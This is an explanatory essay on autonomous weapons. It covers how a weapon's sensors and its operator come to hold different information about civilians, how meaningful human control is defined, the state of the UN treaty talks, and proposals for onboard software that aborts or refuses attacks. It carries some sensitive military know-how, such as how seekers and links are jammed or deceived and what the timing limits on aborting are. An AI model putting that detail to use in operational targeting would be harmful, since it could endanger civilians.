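# Who should decide when an autonomous weapon and its operator have different information about risk to civilians

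## How a weapon and its operator come to know different things

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. This definition closely follows the one in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces. An early example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have since adopted it. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places.

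A shell in flight records nothing. An autonomous weapon carries sensors and software, and on the way to the target these can register a civilian or a friendly soldier whom the person in charge of the attack cannot see. That person, in turn, can know of things that leave no trace in any sensor. When the weapon or the person holds information about the target area that the other lacks, there is an information asymmetry, and somebody must have settled which of the two gets to act on it. ("Know", said of a weapon, means only that its memory holds data on which its software can act.)

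### The people, the loop and the rules

The operator is the person who launches the weapon, supervises it or can stop it during an attack. The commander is the person who authorises the attack and answers for it in the chain of command. One person may be both in a small unit, but in a larger attack they may sit in different buildings and see different screens, so a warning that reaches the commander's staff may not have reached the operator.

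Weapons specialists speak of a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has approved the target. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in after launch. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category and "on the loop" with its "operator-supervised" one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often assume that it does. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

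The same hardware can move between these positions. The arms company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision to attack or abort, which puts the operator in the loop.

In September 2026, 128 states agreed on a common description of autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The chair of the talks said, in a United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a particular enemy formation that people have picked out from a class of targets within which the system finds the individual object. When people approve only a class, such as mobile missile launchers, nobody has looked at the particular vehicle, or at who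 is standing next to it, before launch.

Three rules of the law of armed conflict depend on what the attacker knows about the target area. Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack, most of them in Article 57 of a 1977 treaty, require attackers to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack when the facts change.

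### From the sensor to the screen

The weapon and its operator have different information even before launch. According to Sari, people choose the classes of object that the weapon may attack, build the profiles that describe them and set how certain a match must be. The weapon then searches for matches and selects the individual object to attack. It carries the profiles, but the intelligence behind them stays at headquarters, where the computers can process far more than a munition can.

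A weapon's sensor records only what it was built to detect. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area while it searches, picks up radar signals, compares each one with a library of known air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack. A family living beside the radar emits no such signal, so this process cannot detect them.

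Cameras record more but have their own blind spots. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a 2023 paper by an American research organisation that analysed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, notes that modern battlefield sensors favour infrared, where coloured protective emblems are harder to see. An infrared camera measures radiated heat, and at night the red and white paint on a hospital wall settle at much the same temperature. The red cross can therefore disappear from the image, though anyone with a torch would see it from the street. The camera also cannot see people through a concrete roof.

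The software then turns the image into labels. It can learn to report "person" or "lorry", but "civilian" is a legal status, and no pattern of pixels corresponds to it. Sari discusses a related difficulty with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. Its software classifies an object by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its accuracy depends on how closely the two match. Confidence thresholds can also keep information from the operator. Suppose the software reports a person only when its confidence score passes 0.8, and a child half hidden behind a car scores 0.6. Neither the guidance system nor the operator receives a report. This is a miss, a failure to detect a civilian who is there. Engineers could lower the threshold to 0.5, and the software would then report the child, but it would also report some dogs and bin bags as people.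 Each of those is a false alarm, a report of a civilian who is not there.

The weapon sends video to its operator over a radio link of limited capacity, so the transmitter discards fine detail and may drop whole frames. If it cuts the resolution to a quarter in each direction, a child who covers 20 by 8 pixels in the onboard image covers only 5 by 2 in the operator's, or 10 pixels instead of 160. The weapon may never transmit the software's scores for objects it rejected.

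An enemy can also jam the link. The Department of Defense lists degraded communications, jamming, spoofing (the feeding of false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure in these weapons. Some weapons can keep operating without a link. Just Security reports that in June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones that could correct their course and strike after losing their signal. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U can find and attack targets with no link to anyone. Once the link drops, the operator has only the last image received, while the weapon continues to collect new data.

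Operators can miss civilians who are visible on their screens. CNA found that crews fixate on the target and overlook "transient" civilians who arrive during the attack. A cyclist at the edge of the frame can therefore be in the weapon's data and on the operator's monitor, and the operator can still say afterwards that the street was empty. Crews who follow a vehicle for a long time can also mistake a civilian vehicle for it and follow that one instead. CNA proposes software that would raise an alert in both situations.

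All of this happens in seconds, but the information that justified the attack may be much older. Sari notes that lawyers may review a target days or weeks before an attack, working from a file rather than seeing the target itself. He cites an example from the British military manual, in which an enemy headquarters stops being a lawful target once the unit has moved out. The delay is shorter in a hypothetical case from Just Security, where a brigade launches drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The drones' cameras now have more recent information, but their images may not show which tanks belonged to the original formation, and the scouts' report may be the better guide.

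A weapon and its operator can also have different information about friendly soldiers. Many armies have their units report satellite positions to a shared map. If the map reaches the operator's headquarters but not the weapon, the weapon's camera shows only armed people, with nothing to identify them as friendly. The weapon can also have information that the operator lacks. An identification friend-or-foe system sends a coded query, which a friendly vehicle's transponder answers. If the weapon carries the equipment that sends the query, it receives the answer, but on a poor link the operator may not. Soldiers on foot often carry no transponder, and position reports can be minutes old. Senator Gallego's office (2026) put six questions to the US defence secretary, including how the updated directive would prevent autonomous systems from causing friendly fire (mistaken attacks on one's own or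 allied forces).

### What the operator can know and the weapon cannot sense

Much of what would make an attack wrong is invisible from the air. If lessons at a school end at one o'clock, a camera above it at 12:55 records a building and an empty yard, just as it did at 12:30. An operator who has the timetable knows that the yard will be full of children in five minutes. Software could use the timetable too, but only if somebody had foreseen that it would matter and loaded it.

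A ceasefire has no physical signature. If two armies agree to stop firing at 14:00, a tank gives off the same heat at 14:01 as it did at 13:59. Someone has to send the weapon a message about the ceasefire, and a weapon that nobody can reach will keep following its earlier orders.

Deception widens the gap further because it is meant to mislead the sensors. A wooden tank with a heater inside can look real to an infrared sensor. An informant or an intercepted phone call may expose the trick to the operator's headquarters while every reading aboard the weapon still supports an attack. Such warnings are hard to convey to a machine. In Sari's view, software is good at checking whether two records agree, such as whether a suspect's phone is at a given address, but deciding how far to believe a source takes qualitative judgments that are hard to reduce to formal rules.

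An enemy can also deceive people through their machines. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a military building. Her data feed, which has always been reliable, shows people walking in front of the building. The enemy has taken over the feed and invented them so that she will hold her fire. By coincidence, real civilians are walking past at that moment. Her belief that civilians are there is true, and it is reasonable given the feed's record, but she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. If her headquarters discovers the tampering and tells her, she has good reason to disregard what the feed shows, which puts the real civilians in more danger.

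An operator may not know everything the military has been told. Aid organisations tell militaries where their hospitals and convoys are, but according to CNA, the notification systems are incompatible with one another, the formats differ between theatres of war, and the reports arrive late. CNA cites the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as a case that shows the need for better procedures. CNA also described a system, then under development by the US aid agency USAID, that would send such notices over data links directly into military systems. If weapons could read these notices, the operator would lose part of their advantage.

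The operator can also be wrong. The school may have closed when the war began, the informant may be lying, and the reported ceasefire may be only a rumour. An operator who stops an attack because of an outdated school timetable has raised a false alarm, just as software does when it mistakes a dog for a child.

### A child enters the building

Devitt asks whether a missile should be able to abort by itself if a child walks into the target building after launch, and she counts a weapon's faster access to information as a reason to consider using it. She gives no timings. The attack described here and all its figures are invented.

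A commander has authorised attacks on enemy command posts in one district. A missile searches the district, and its software selects a house whose antennas and parked vehicles match the profile of a command post. An operator on the loop watches the video and can stop the attack. Six seconds before impact, the missile's camera detects a child entering through the front door.

| Seconds before impact | What happens | Time used |
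|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | The onboard camera detects the child | – |
| 4.5 | The image appears on the operator's screen | 1.5 s video delay |
| 2.5 | The operator recognises a child and sends the abort command | 2 s recognition |
| 1.0 | The command reaches the missile | 1.5 s return delay |
| 0 | Impact | 1 s left to divert |

The operator has 6 − (1.5 + 2 + 1.5) = 1 second to spare, which is too little time to ask the commander. If the operator takes three seconds to recognise the child instead of two, the command arrives at the moment of impact.

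Whether one second is enough depends on how sharply the missile can turn. If it can accelerate sideways at a steady 20 metres per second squared, about twice the pull of gravity, it moves ½ × 20 × t² metres off its path in t seconds. That gives 10 metres in one second and 360 metres in six. Ten metres may put the warhead in the street, or in the house next door. The 360 metres are available only if the onboard software turns the missile away at once, without waiting for anyone. (The formula is rough, and it leaves out the time that the software and the steering fins need.)

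The same lack of time makes it hard for the operator to correct the software when it is wrong. Suppose the "child" is a large dog and the software diverts the missile at the six-second mark. The operator sees the mistake and cancels the diversion, but the command arrives five seconds after the turn began. By then the missile is about 250 metres off course and heading for ground that nobody has checked.

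The operator has more time when the information reaches them first, because they don't have to wait for video. If a colleague calls out that children are sheltering in the cellar, the operator can send the abort command as late as 2.5 seconds before impact and still leave the missile the one second it needs. The return delay cannot be shortened, however, and if the enemy is jamming the link, the command won't reach the missile at all.

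### Four cases

The same house can produce four different situations, and a friendly soldier could take the child's place in any of them.

In one case, only the weapon detects civilians. The attack on the house begins this way, because only the missile has the image of the child for the first second and a half. If the operator is watching the vehicles in the yard, this remains true until impact. The operator cannot distinguish a correct detection that nobody else can confirm from a false alarm.

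In another case, only the operator knows about the civilians. A neighbour has telephoned to say that the children are in the cellar, but the missile's data show an ordinary house. The difficulty is reversed, because nothing aboard the missile can distinguish a well-founded order to stop from an operator's error or a command forged by the enemy.

The weapon and its operator can also have the same data and interpret it differently. For example, the software might classify a small figure in a doorway as a child, while the operator, looking at the same frames, sees a crouching soldier. A sharper image might resolve that disagreement, but it would not have helped in a case that Devitt takes from the writer Paul Scharre. In Afghanistan, a little girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not treat her as a target, but a weapon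 programmed to apply the legal categories might have, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The soldiers and the weapon would have had the same facts, that a girl was there with a radio, but differed on whether those facts made her a target.

Finally, the weapon and its operator may both miss the civilians. Suppose a family is asleep under a concrete roof, the weapon's camera records only the roof, and no one has told the operator's headquarters about them. Neither the weapon nor the operator has any reason to stop, so changing which one decides would not help the family. Only better information before the attack, or tighter limits on where such weapons may go, could help them. CNA reports that after strikes on buildings a common reaction is "I didn't know there were people there!" Most of the incidents it studied involved poor knowledge of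 the civilian surroundings, but it does not sort them by whether the missing information was in a sensor's data, in someone's files or nowhere.

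## The view that the operator decides and must be told what the weapon knows

One answer to the case of the child in the doorway is that the operator should decide whether the attack continues, and that the weapon must send the operator whatever it has detected. The operator can act on the image of the child only if the abort command works, and will let the missile continue if the image never arrives.

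This view starts from the need for someone to be accountable for a killing. A missile has no conscience and cannot stand trial. The law of armed conflict places its duties on states and people, so a person has to judge whether the target justifies the risk to people nearby. Like a surgeon who operates without seeing an available X-ray, an operator cannot make an informed judgement without being told the decisive fact that the weapon has detected.

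Supporters can accept that the weapon's camera sees better than the operator and treat that as a reason to send its findings to the operator. They can add that information travels more easily in that direction. A missile can send the operator a picture of a child in a second or two, but the operator can't easily send the missile a half-trusted rumour about children in the cellar, or the reasons for half trusting it. If both kinds of information are to be combined before impact, a person will usually have to combine them.

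The same arrangement covers cases in which the software is wrong. If the software identifies a large dog as a child, the operator looks at the picture and lets the attack continue, so the missile does not turn towards ground that nobody has checked. The arrangement also covers friendly soldiers. When a vehicle's transponder answers the missile's coded query, the missile can send the reply to the operator in a message of a few bytes.

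### Where the requirement came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" has included a demand for information since Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in a 2013 report. It means that people must have enough information, time and power to intervene for the attack to be their decision. In an article for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco reproduces the report's three elements: information, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Under the first element, the operator and the planners need "adequate contextual information on the target area of an attack", and must also know why the system proposed a particular object as a target, what the mission is for and what the weapon's effects will be. A child at the front door is clearly part of that context. But the element includes no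 time requirement, so it's unclear whether an operator who had adequate information at launch must also receive what the camera records afterwards.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how militaries use existing weapons and proposed a test tied to the law. Operators must be trained, use a well-tested weapon, make informed, conscious decisions, and have "sufficient information to ensure the lawfulness of the action they are taking". Horowitz and Scharre judge lawfulness by what the operators know about the target, the weapon and the context. On a strict reading, the missile's operator might not need the later image of the child, because the attack was lawful on the information available at launch and that information was therefore sufficient. On a more generous reading, an operator who can still stop the missile is still taking an action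 and needs the image.

Their example of adequate control is a fighter pilot with only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, but Horowitz and Scharre still count the decision as the pilot's. So an operator who learns about the child from a machine can still be in control. They also describe a disagreement about what the phrase adds to existing law. Some people see human control as a way to comply with the law of war, in which case the operator needs only the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. Others see it as a separate requirement, and for them an attack could follow every existing rule and still be illegitimate because nobody was really in control of it.

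Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, asked for more than either earlier text. (Moyes was managing partner of Article 36.) In their view, a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, has no substantive control. They therefore require "accurate information for the user" about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. They also want the technology to be transparent, so that an operator can query its goals and reasoning and get enough feedback to follow what it is doing in its surroundings. For the missile, these requirements come close to a duty to send the operator the image of the child.

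Roff and Moyes's definition also requires "a potential for timely intervention". "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm at stake. People cannot act within picoseconds, and Roff and Moyes accept that another system or process may intervene instead. An automatic abort aboard the missile could then form part of human control, as long as some person still answered for the result. Accepting this would be a large concession for anyone who thinks the operator must always make the choice.

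Trabucco objects in a Modern War Institute article that the information element adds nothing, because the law already obliges attackers to gather such facts. She may be right about that duty, but it doesn't settle whether a manufacturer has to build a missile that reports what its camera detects. Of these definitions, only the one by Roff and Moyes goes far towards setting that engineering requirement.

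### What the operator is for

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give the person in control three roles. The person is a fail-safe against breaches of the law, the one who is accountable, and the moral agent who decides about other people's lives, bodies and property.

As a fail-safe, the operator is meant to catch the software's mistakes. If the software labels the child a dog and the missile flies on, an operator who looks at the image may save the child. But in the case described, the software is right, and involving the operator takes five of the six available seconds. Anyone who cared only about preventing the breach might prefer the missile to turn away by itself, with the operator as a second check. The fail-safe role is a reason to send the operator the image, but it doesn't show that only the operator should act on it.

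Another reason to tell the operator is accountability. Suppose the missile hits the house and the child dies. If the image never left the missile, the operator can truthfully tell investigators that the screen showed two parked vehicles and a closed door. The commander authorised attacks on command posts, and the programmers built what the contract described. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that international criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and it may be impossible to find any of these in anyone involved. Sending the image gives the knowledge to someone who could act on it, provided it arrives in time. If the alert came half a second before impact, investigators would have a person to blame, but that person would have had no chance to save the child.

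The operator's moral role is the hardest to hand to software. Suppose the command post is directing rockets at a town, so calling off the attack would lead to deaths there. Someone then has to weigh the child's life against the lives of people in the town. Amoroso and Tamburrini present the human-dignity argument that a person must make this decision, and the argument would be just as strong if software came to make fewer mistakes than operators do. The argument is stronger for requiring a moral agent to approve killing the child than to approve sparing the child, because turning the missile away takes no life unless it comes down on someone else or the rockets keep falling.

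Amoroso and Tamburrini would object to this attack even before the child appeared. They rank human control in five levels, from a person selecting the target and starting the attack down to a program doing both alone, and they consider the lowest level incompatible with meaningful control. By default they want a person to choose the target, either unaided or from a program's suggestions. They are willing to consider human-on-the-loop weapons for defending occupied sites or vehicles, and they mention the Phalanx. The missile in the example selects a house by itself in an inhabited district while an operator watches, so under their default a person would have to choose the house instead. But a child can also walk into a house that a person has chosen, so the operator would still need to be sent new information after launch.

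### What has to reach the screen

An operator who receives every frame from the camera may still not notice the child. Amoroso and Tamburrini set two design conditions for keeping operators informed. Interpretability requires giving operators enough humanly understandable information about how the machine is processing its data. Explainability requires giving them an account of why the machine is suggesting or about to take a course of action. Roff and Moyes add that designers should have a practical user in mind, not an ideal one in a laboratory. The operator's screen might show an outline around the figure in the doorway, the software's confidence score, the features that led it to choose the house, and the number of seconds left to abort.

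The alert software that CNA proposes would point out people newly in view, such as the child, and protected symbols, such as a red cross on a roof. The symbol alerts would work at night only if the markings showed up in infrared. Both kinds of alert leave the decision with the operator. They are also less demanding than full explainability, because a box around a moving figure is useful even if nobody can say why the software drew it.

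The wording of an alert affects how people respond to it. Trabucco, in the Modern War Institute article, compares a display that gives a 95 per cent probability that the target is an enemy force with one that emphasises the 5 per cent probability that it isn't. The two are equivalent, but an operator might attack after seeing the first and hold back after seeing the second. She asks whether a person has meaningful control if the choice of display can change the outcome. A defender of operator control could reply that every source of information has this problem, including a nervous scout on a radio. Still, the display's designer, whom the operator may never meet, has some influence over every attack made with it.

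Too many alerts are also a problem, and a lower confidence threshold brings more false alarms. If an operator supervises ten munitions and each raises one alert a minute (invented figures), an alert arrives every six seconds on average. Checking each one for two seconds would take a third of the operator's time, and more than one would sometimes arrive at once. An engineer can reduce the load by raising the threshold, but then more children would go undetected. The military can instead give each operator fewer weapons.

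It may also be unclear what counts as "the weapon" when deciding what information the operator should have. The description that states agreed on in September 2026 covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that in a network one sensor may capture the data, a separate program may process it and a third component may attack, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. The only image of the child might then be on a neighbouring drone. A rule that covered only the missile's own memory would miss that image, so the duty to inform the operator has to extend to every component that supplies information for the attack.

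### Whether one second is enough

In the attack on the house the operator had one second to spare, and we may reasonably doubt that an alert would achieve anything in that time. Diplomats have debated the same problem with real weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the experts' final session, records Singapore objecting to a phrase that would have had people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive "in a matter of seconds" and a person probably could not intervene meaningfully.

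An alert saves time because the operator no longer has to find the child in the picture. With the delays used earlier (1.5 seconds for the image to arrive and 1.5 seconds for the command to return), the result depends heavily on how fast the operator recognises what is there. The one-second figure for an alert is invented, like the other figures.

| Operator's situation | Recognition time | Time left to turn | Distance off course |
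|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the vehicles | 3 s | 0 s | 0 m |
| Watching the door, no alert | 2 s | 1 s | 10 m |
| An alert marks the child | 1 s | 2 s | 40 m |

The distance grows with the square of the time, so cutting recognition time by one second quadruples it, from 10 metres to 40. That could take the missile clear of the house, but someone still has to make sure that nobody is standing where it lands.

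The timing is also partly a matter of choice. To move 40 metres off course after an alert, the missile must detect the child six seconds before impact, which at 250 metres per second means its camera must make out a child from 1,500 metres. A drone that flies at 40 metres per second and turns as sharply needs to detect the child from only 240 metres, and one that can circle may break off and come round again. A military that wants its operators to decide can buy slower weapons, better cameras or faster links. Singapore's example differs because a ship's crew cannot control the speed of an incoming missile, whereas a commander who attacks a house usually has some say over when to attack and with which weapon.

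None of this helps with a child who enters the area three seconds before impact. Even with an alert, it takes four seconds for the image to reach the operator, the operator to react and the command to reach the weapon, so the abort arrives one second too late.

Another difficulty with the fast case is that an operator who aborts within a second of an alert hasn't weighed much. They have followed a drill, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes them less likely to notice the dog. A supporter can answer that the operator made the judgement earlier, when they learned the drill and accepted the reason for it, like a driver who brakes for a ball in the road. That seems a fair defence of stopping, but it would be a poor defence of a one-second decision to carry on.

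Someone also has to decide in advance what the weapon does if the operator doesn't respond. Trabucco's Modern War Institute article opens with an imagined drone that finds enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and sends a request for permission to strike. With three seconds left for a good shot, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The operator had been alerted and asked for a decision, but the software treated silence as permission. If the operator is to decide, the weapon must not attack without a reply, at least once someone has raised a doubt about civilians. The military disadvantage is that an enemy can then prevent an attack by jamming the link.

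### When the operator cannot know enough

Better alerts do not help in the case of the child who arrives late, or with weapons that nobody can reach after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, and several campaign groups draw the stricter conclusion that the military should not use a weapon if its user cannot know enough.

They worry about how little the user may know at launch. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces a passage in which the ICRC describes an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, so that "the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". The user may also not know when or where the weapon will strike. An artillery officer may not know about the child either, but has chosen which house to hit and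 when, and can ask someone to look at the house first.

The ICRC holds that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of the particular attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It does not conclude that someone must be able to steer the weapon throughout its flight. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the experts' session that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC would prohibit the systems whose effects are hardest to control and restrict the rest. One restriction would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The house in the example is military only because of how the enemy is using it. If the staff moves out and a family moves in, the antennas may stay on the roof and the house may still match the target profile. Under the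 ICRC's rule, the commander could not have sent the missile to look for such houses.

The rule would be strictest where people are the targets. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target human beings directly. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems. The coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) also wants negotiators to address a prohibition. Missing information helps explain why people are a special case. A tank remains a tank from one minute to the next, but whether soldiers may attack a person can depend on whether that person is fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. Sensors register little of this, as the girl with the radio whom Scharre's team met in Afghanistan illustrates.

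But a ban on anti-personnel systems would not have saved the child in the doorway, because the missile was attacking a command post and the child was a bystander. The limits on objects, places and times would do more to protect bystanders, though some risk would remain because children can also be near military targets such as tanks.

A second objection is that the military might instead use a weapon that cannot detect civilians. A commander who is not allowed to send the missile may fire a shell, which has no camera and cannot turn away. If the shell hits the same house at the same moment, the stricter rule has removed the only device that could have detected the child. The ICRC's position is more convincing if the alternative is no attack, or a weapon that a person aims at a house someone has just checked. It is weaker if the attack goes ahead with older intelligence and a weapon less able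 to detect civilians. Which of these happens will vary between armies and from one attack to the next.

### The treaty talks

States have discussed limits of this kind since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The members' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a draft. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says a good deal about information, nearly all of it about the weapon in general. Under the draft, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators in what the weapons can and cannot do, take measures against automation bias and provide understandable interfaces. An operator could have all of this, know the camera's error rate and still learn nothing about this particular child. No clause requires anyone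 to build a weapon that reports its detections during an attack.

The draft's clause on stopping the weapon also has a gap. States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A missile with a self-destruct timer and no radio link would satisfy the second option, although the operator could not stop it after launch. A separate clause is nearer to the ICRC's position. It prohibits the use of weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires.

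Human Rights Watch's January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the new draft no longer required effects to be "explainable to those responsible for their use". By September the draft again contained provisions on explainability. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) listed them among the elements worth keeping, along with the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon and an assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission parameters.

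At the September session, delegates argued over how much intervention the text implied, and part of the argument was about word order. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to the older "human judgment and control", because the older phrase might suggest that a person controls the weapon continuously while it operates. The US directive on autonomous weapons avoids this problem by using only "judgment". Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the new phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Canada said the listed measures were not cumulative obligations, while the ICRC called them a minimum and pointed out that some required only that a user be able to do something, not that the user do it. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September.

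The treaty's members then met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November and overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but that by Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. By about two on Saturday morning, it had become a proposal to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the states had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

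Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, under the final decision, the experts will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

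The decision contains no duty to inform the operator or to keep the weapon within the operator's reach. The experts could still write both duties into the instrument, but any one of the 128 states can block its adoption.

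## The view that the weapon may refuse to attack

A second answer to the case of the child in the doorway is that the weapon may refuse to attack. It may decline or abort an attack that a person has ordered because of what its sensors detect, but it may not attack anything that a person has not authorised. This view makes a general rule of an option in the treaty experts' draft of December 2025, which would allow a weapon that can destroy or deactivate itself, even if nobody can reach it after launch.

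On this view, the missile may hit the house only if the commander has authorised the attack and the onboard software has found no reason to stop. The operator keeps the abort button and can still end the attack after a phone call about children in the cellar. The operator loses only the power to make the missile continue after the software has found a reason to stop. The proposals differ on how much of that power to restore.

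Supporters argue that wrongly breaking off an attack is easier to correct than wrongly carrying it out. An army can usually attack a command post again later, but nobody can undo an attack that kills a child. Onboard software can also turn a missile away seconds before an operator's command could reach it. In 2021 Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, added that a malfunctioning checking system does less damage if it cannot authorise force. They also point out that soldiers may obey an unlawful order because they fear a court martial or being called cowards, whereas software has no career or reputation to protect.

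### What makes the weapon stop

The narrowest proposal comes from two Australian researchers, Galliott and Scholz, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018). They start from accidents with ordinary guided weapons, such as a bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it, or a missile fired at a Red Cross building. They ask why a weapon with an advanced seeker (the sensor that guides it) could not recognise the red cross and abort. They propose a suppressor, a small piece of software with a short, hard-coded list of things the weapon must not hit. The list covers protected symbols, protected sites and signals of surrender, including electronic beacons. Militaries could also load the positions of schools, hospitals and religious sites.

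The suppressor acts only when one of these things is unexpected. A red cross on a clinic near the target stops the weapon if nobody has mentioned the clinic, but not if the planners already know about it and have approved the attack anyway. When the suppressor acts, the weapon follows a failsafe instruction instead of the target order, and the software logs the event for later review.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology use a much larger set of rules in their design. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a 2009 technical report by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a part of a robot's software called the ethical governor, which checks every lethal action that the rest of the software proposes. Some of its rules are prohibitions, drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when force may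 be used). Others are obligations, which state what the mission requires the robot to attack. The governor sets a variable called "permission to fire" to true only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so it also blocks lawful shots that the mission does not call for.

The Georgia Tech group tested part of this in a simulation of a real event from 2006, when Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The software correctly showed the user that the mission obliged them to fire on the fighters but that the law prohibited firing near cultural property. The test was modest, because one of the experimenters played the user and the software only had to show the right rules on a screen before the mission, without having to recognise a cemetery.

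Galliott and Scholz doubt that a machine can reason reliably about everything in such a rule book, especially proportionality. They also expect complex rules to introduce fatal errors, particularly where interests conflict. Recognising a red cross is a much simpler task that a weapon could do with existing technology.

Grimal and Pollard, who are lawyers, go in the opposite direction. They want software to examine every order in four stages:

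1. It authenticates the order, checking that it comes from someone entitled to give it.
2. It runs three checks in a continuous loop: distinction, proportionality, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions.
3. It compares the order with the wider law, military manuals and rules of engagement, and looks for signs that the person giving it is acting out of revenge or fear.
4. It refuses the order if any check has failed. Otherwise it lets the order proceed, repeating the checks for as long as the attack lasts.

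Grimal and Pollard consider two simpler tests and reject both. Under the first, the software would refuse only "manifestly" unlawful orders, the minimum that the law expects of a soldier. They find this too weak, because an order can pass the test and still conflict with policy or put civilians at needless risk. The second would include respect for human dignity, which they reject because nobody has defined dignity in a way that a programmer could use. They say the software should operate "as though it was a military lawyer". Such software would have to be very capable, and Grimal and Pollard assume future machines with enough decision-making ability to seem conscious. Their proposal is a legal specification for such a machine.

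### Who can overrule a refusal

In Galliott and Scholz's design, people choose the target before launch. They also decide which protected objects will not stop the weapon, by recording the ones they know are near the target. After launch, the suppressor can cancel the attack without human approval, and people study the log afterwards.

Grimal and Pollard describe three strengths of refusal. In a passive refusal, the software tells the commander what it has found and lets them give a similar order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but still allows a similar one. A preventative refusal also blocks similar orders in future. Passive and active refusals are similar in that the commander can try again after either, but the difference matters when the weapon is in flight. In a passive refusal, the weapon could continue towards the target while it reports the problem, but in an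 active refusal it must turn away.

Grimal and Pollard's main example is a pilot in a dogfight who decides to fire. Because of bad weather or a navigational error, the pilot may not know about civilians below, or about friendly ground troops whom debris could hit, while the aircraft's software has data on them. They recommend a passive or active refusal in such a case. They also suggest that their test might have detected the identification signal from Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988.

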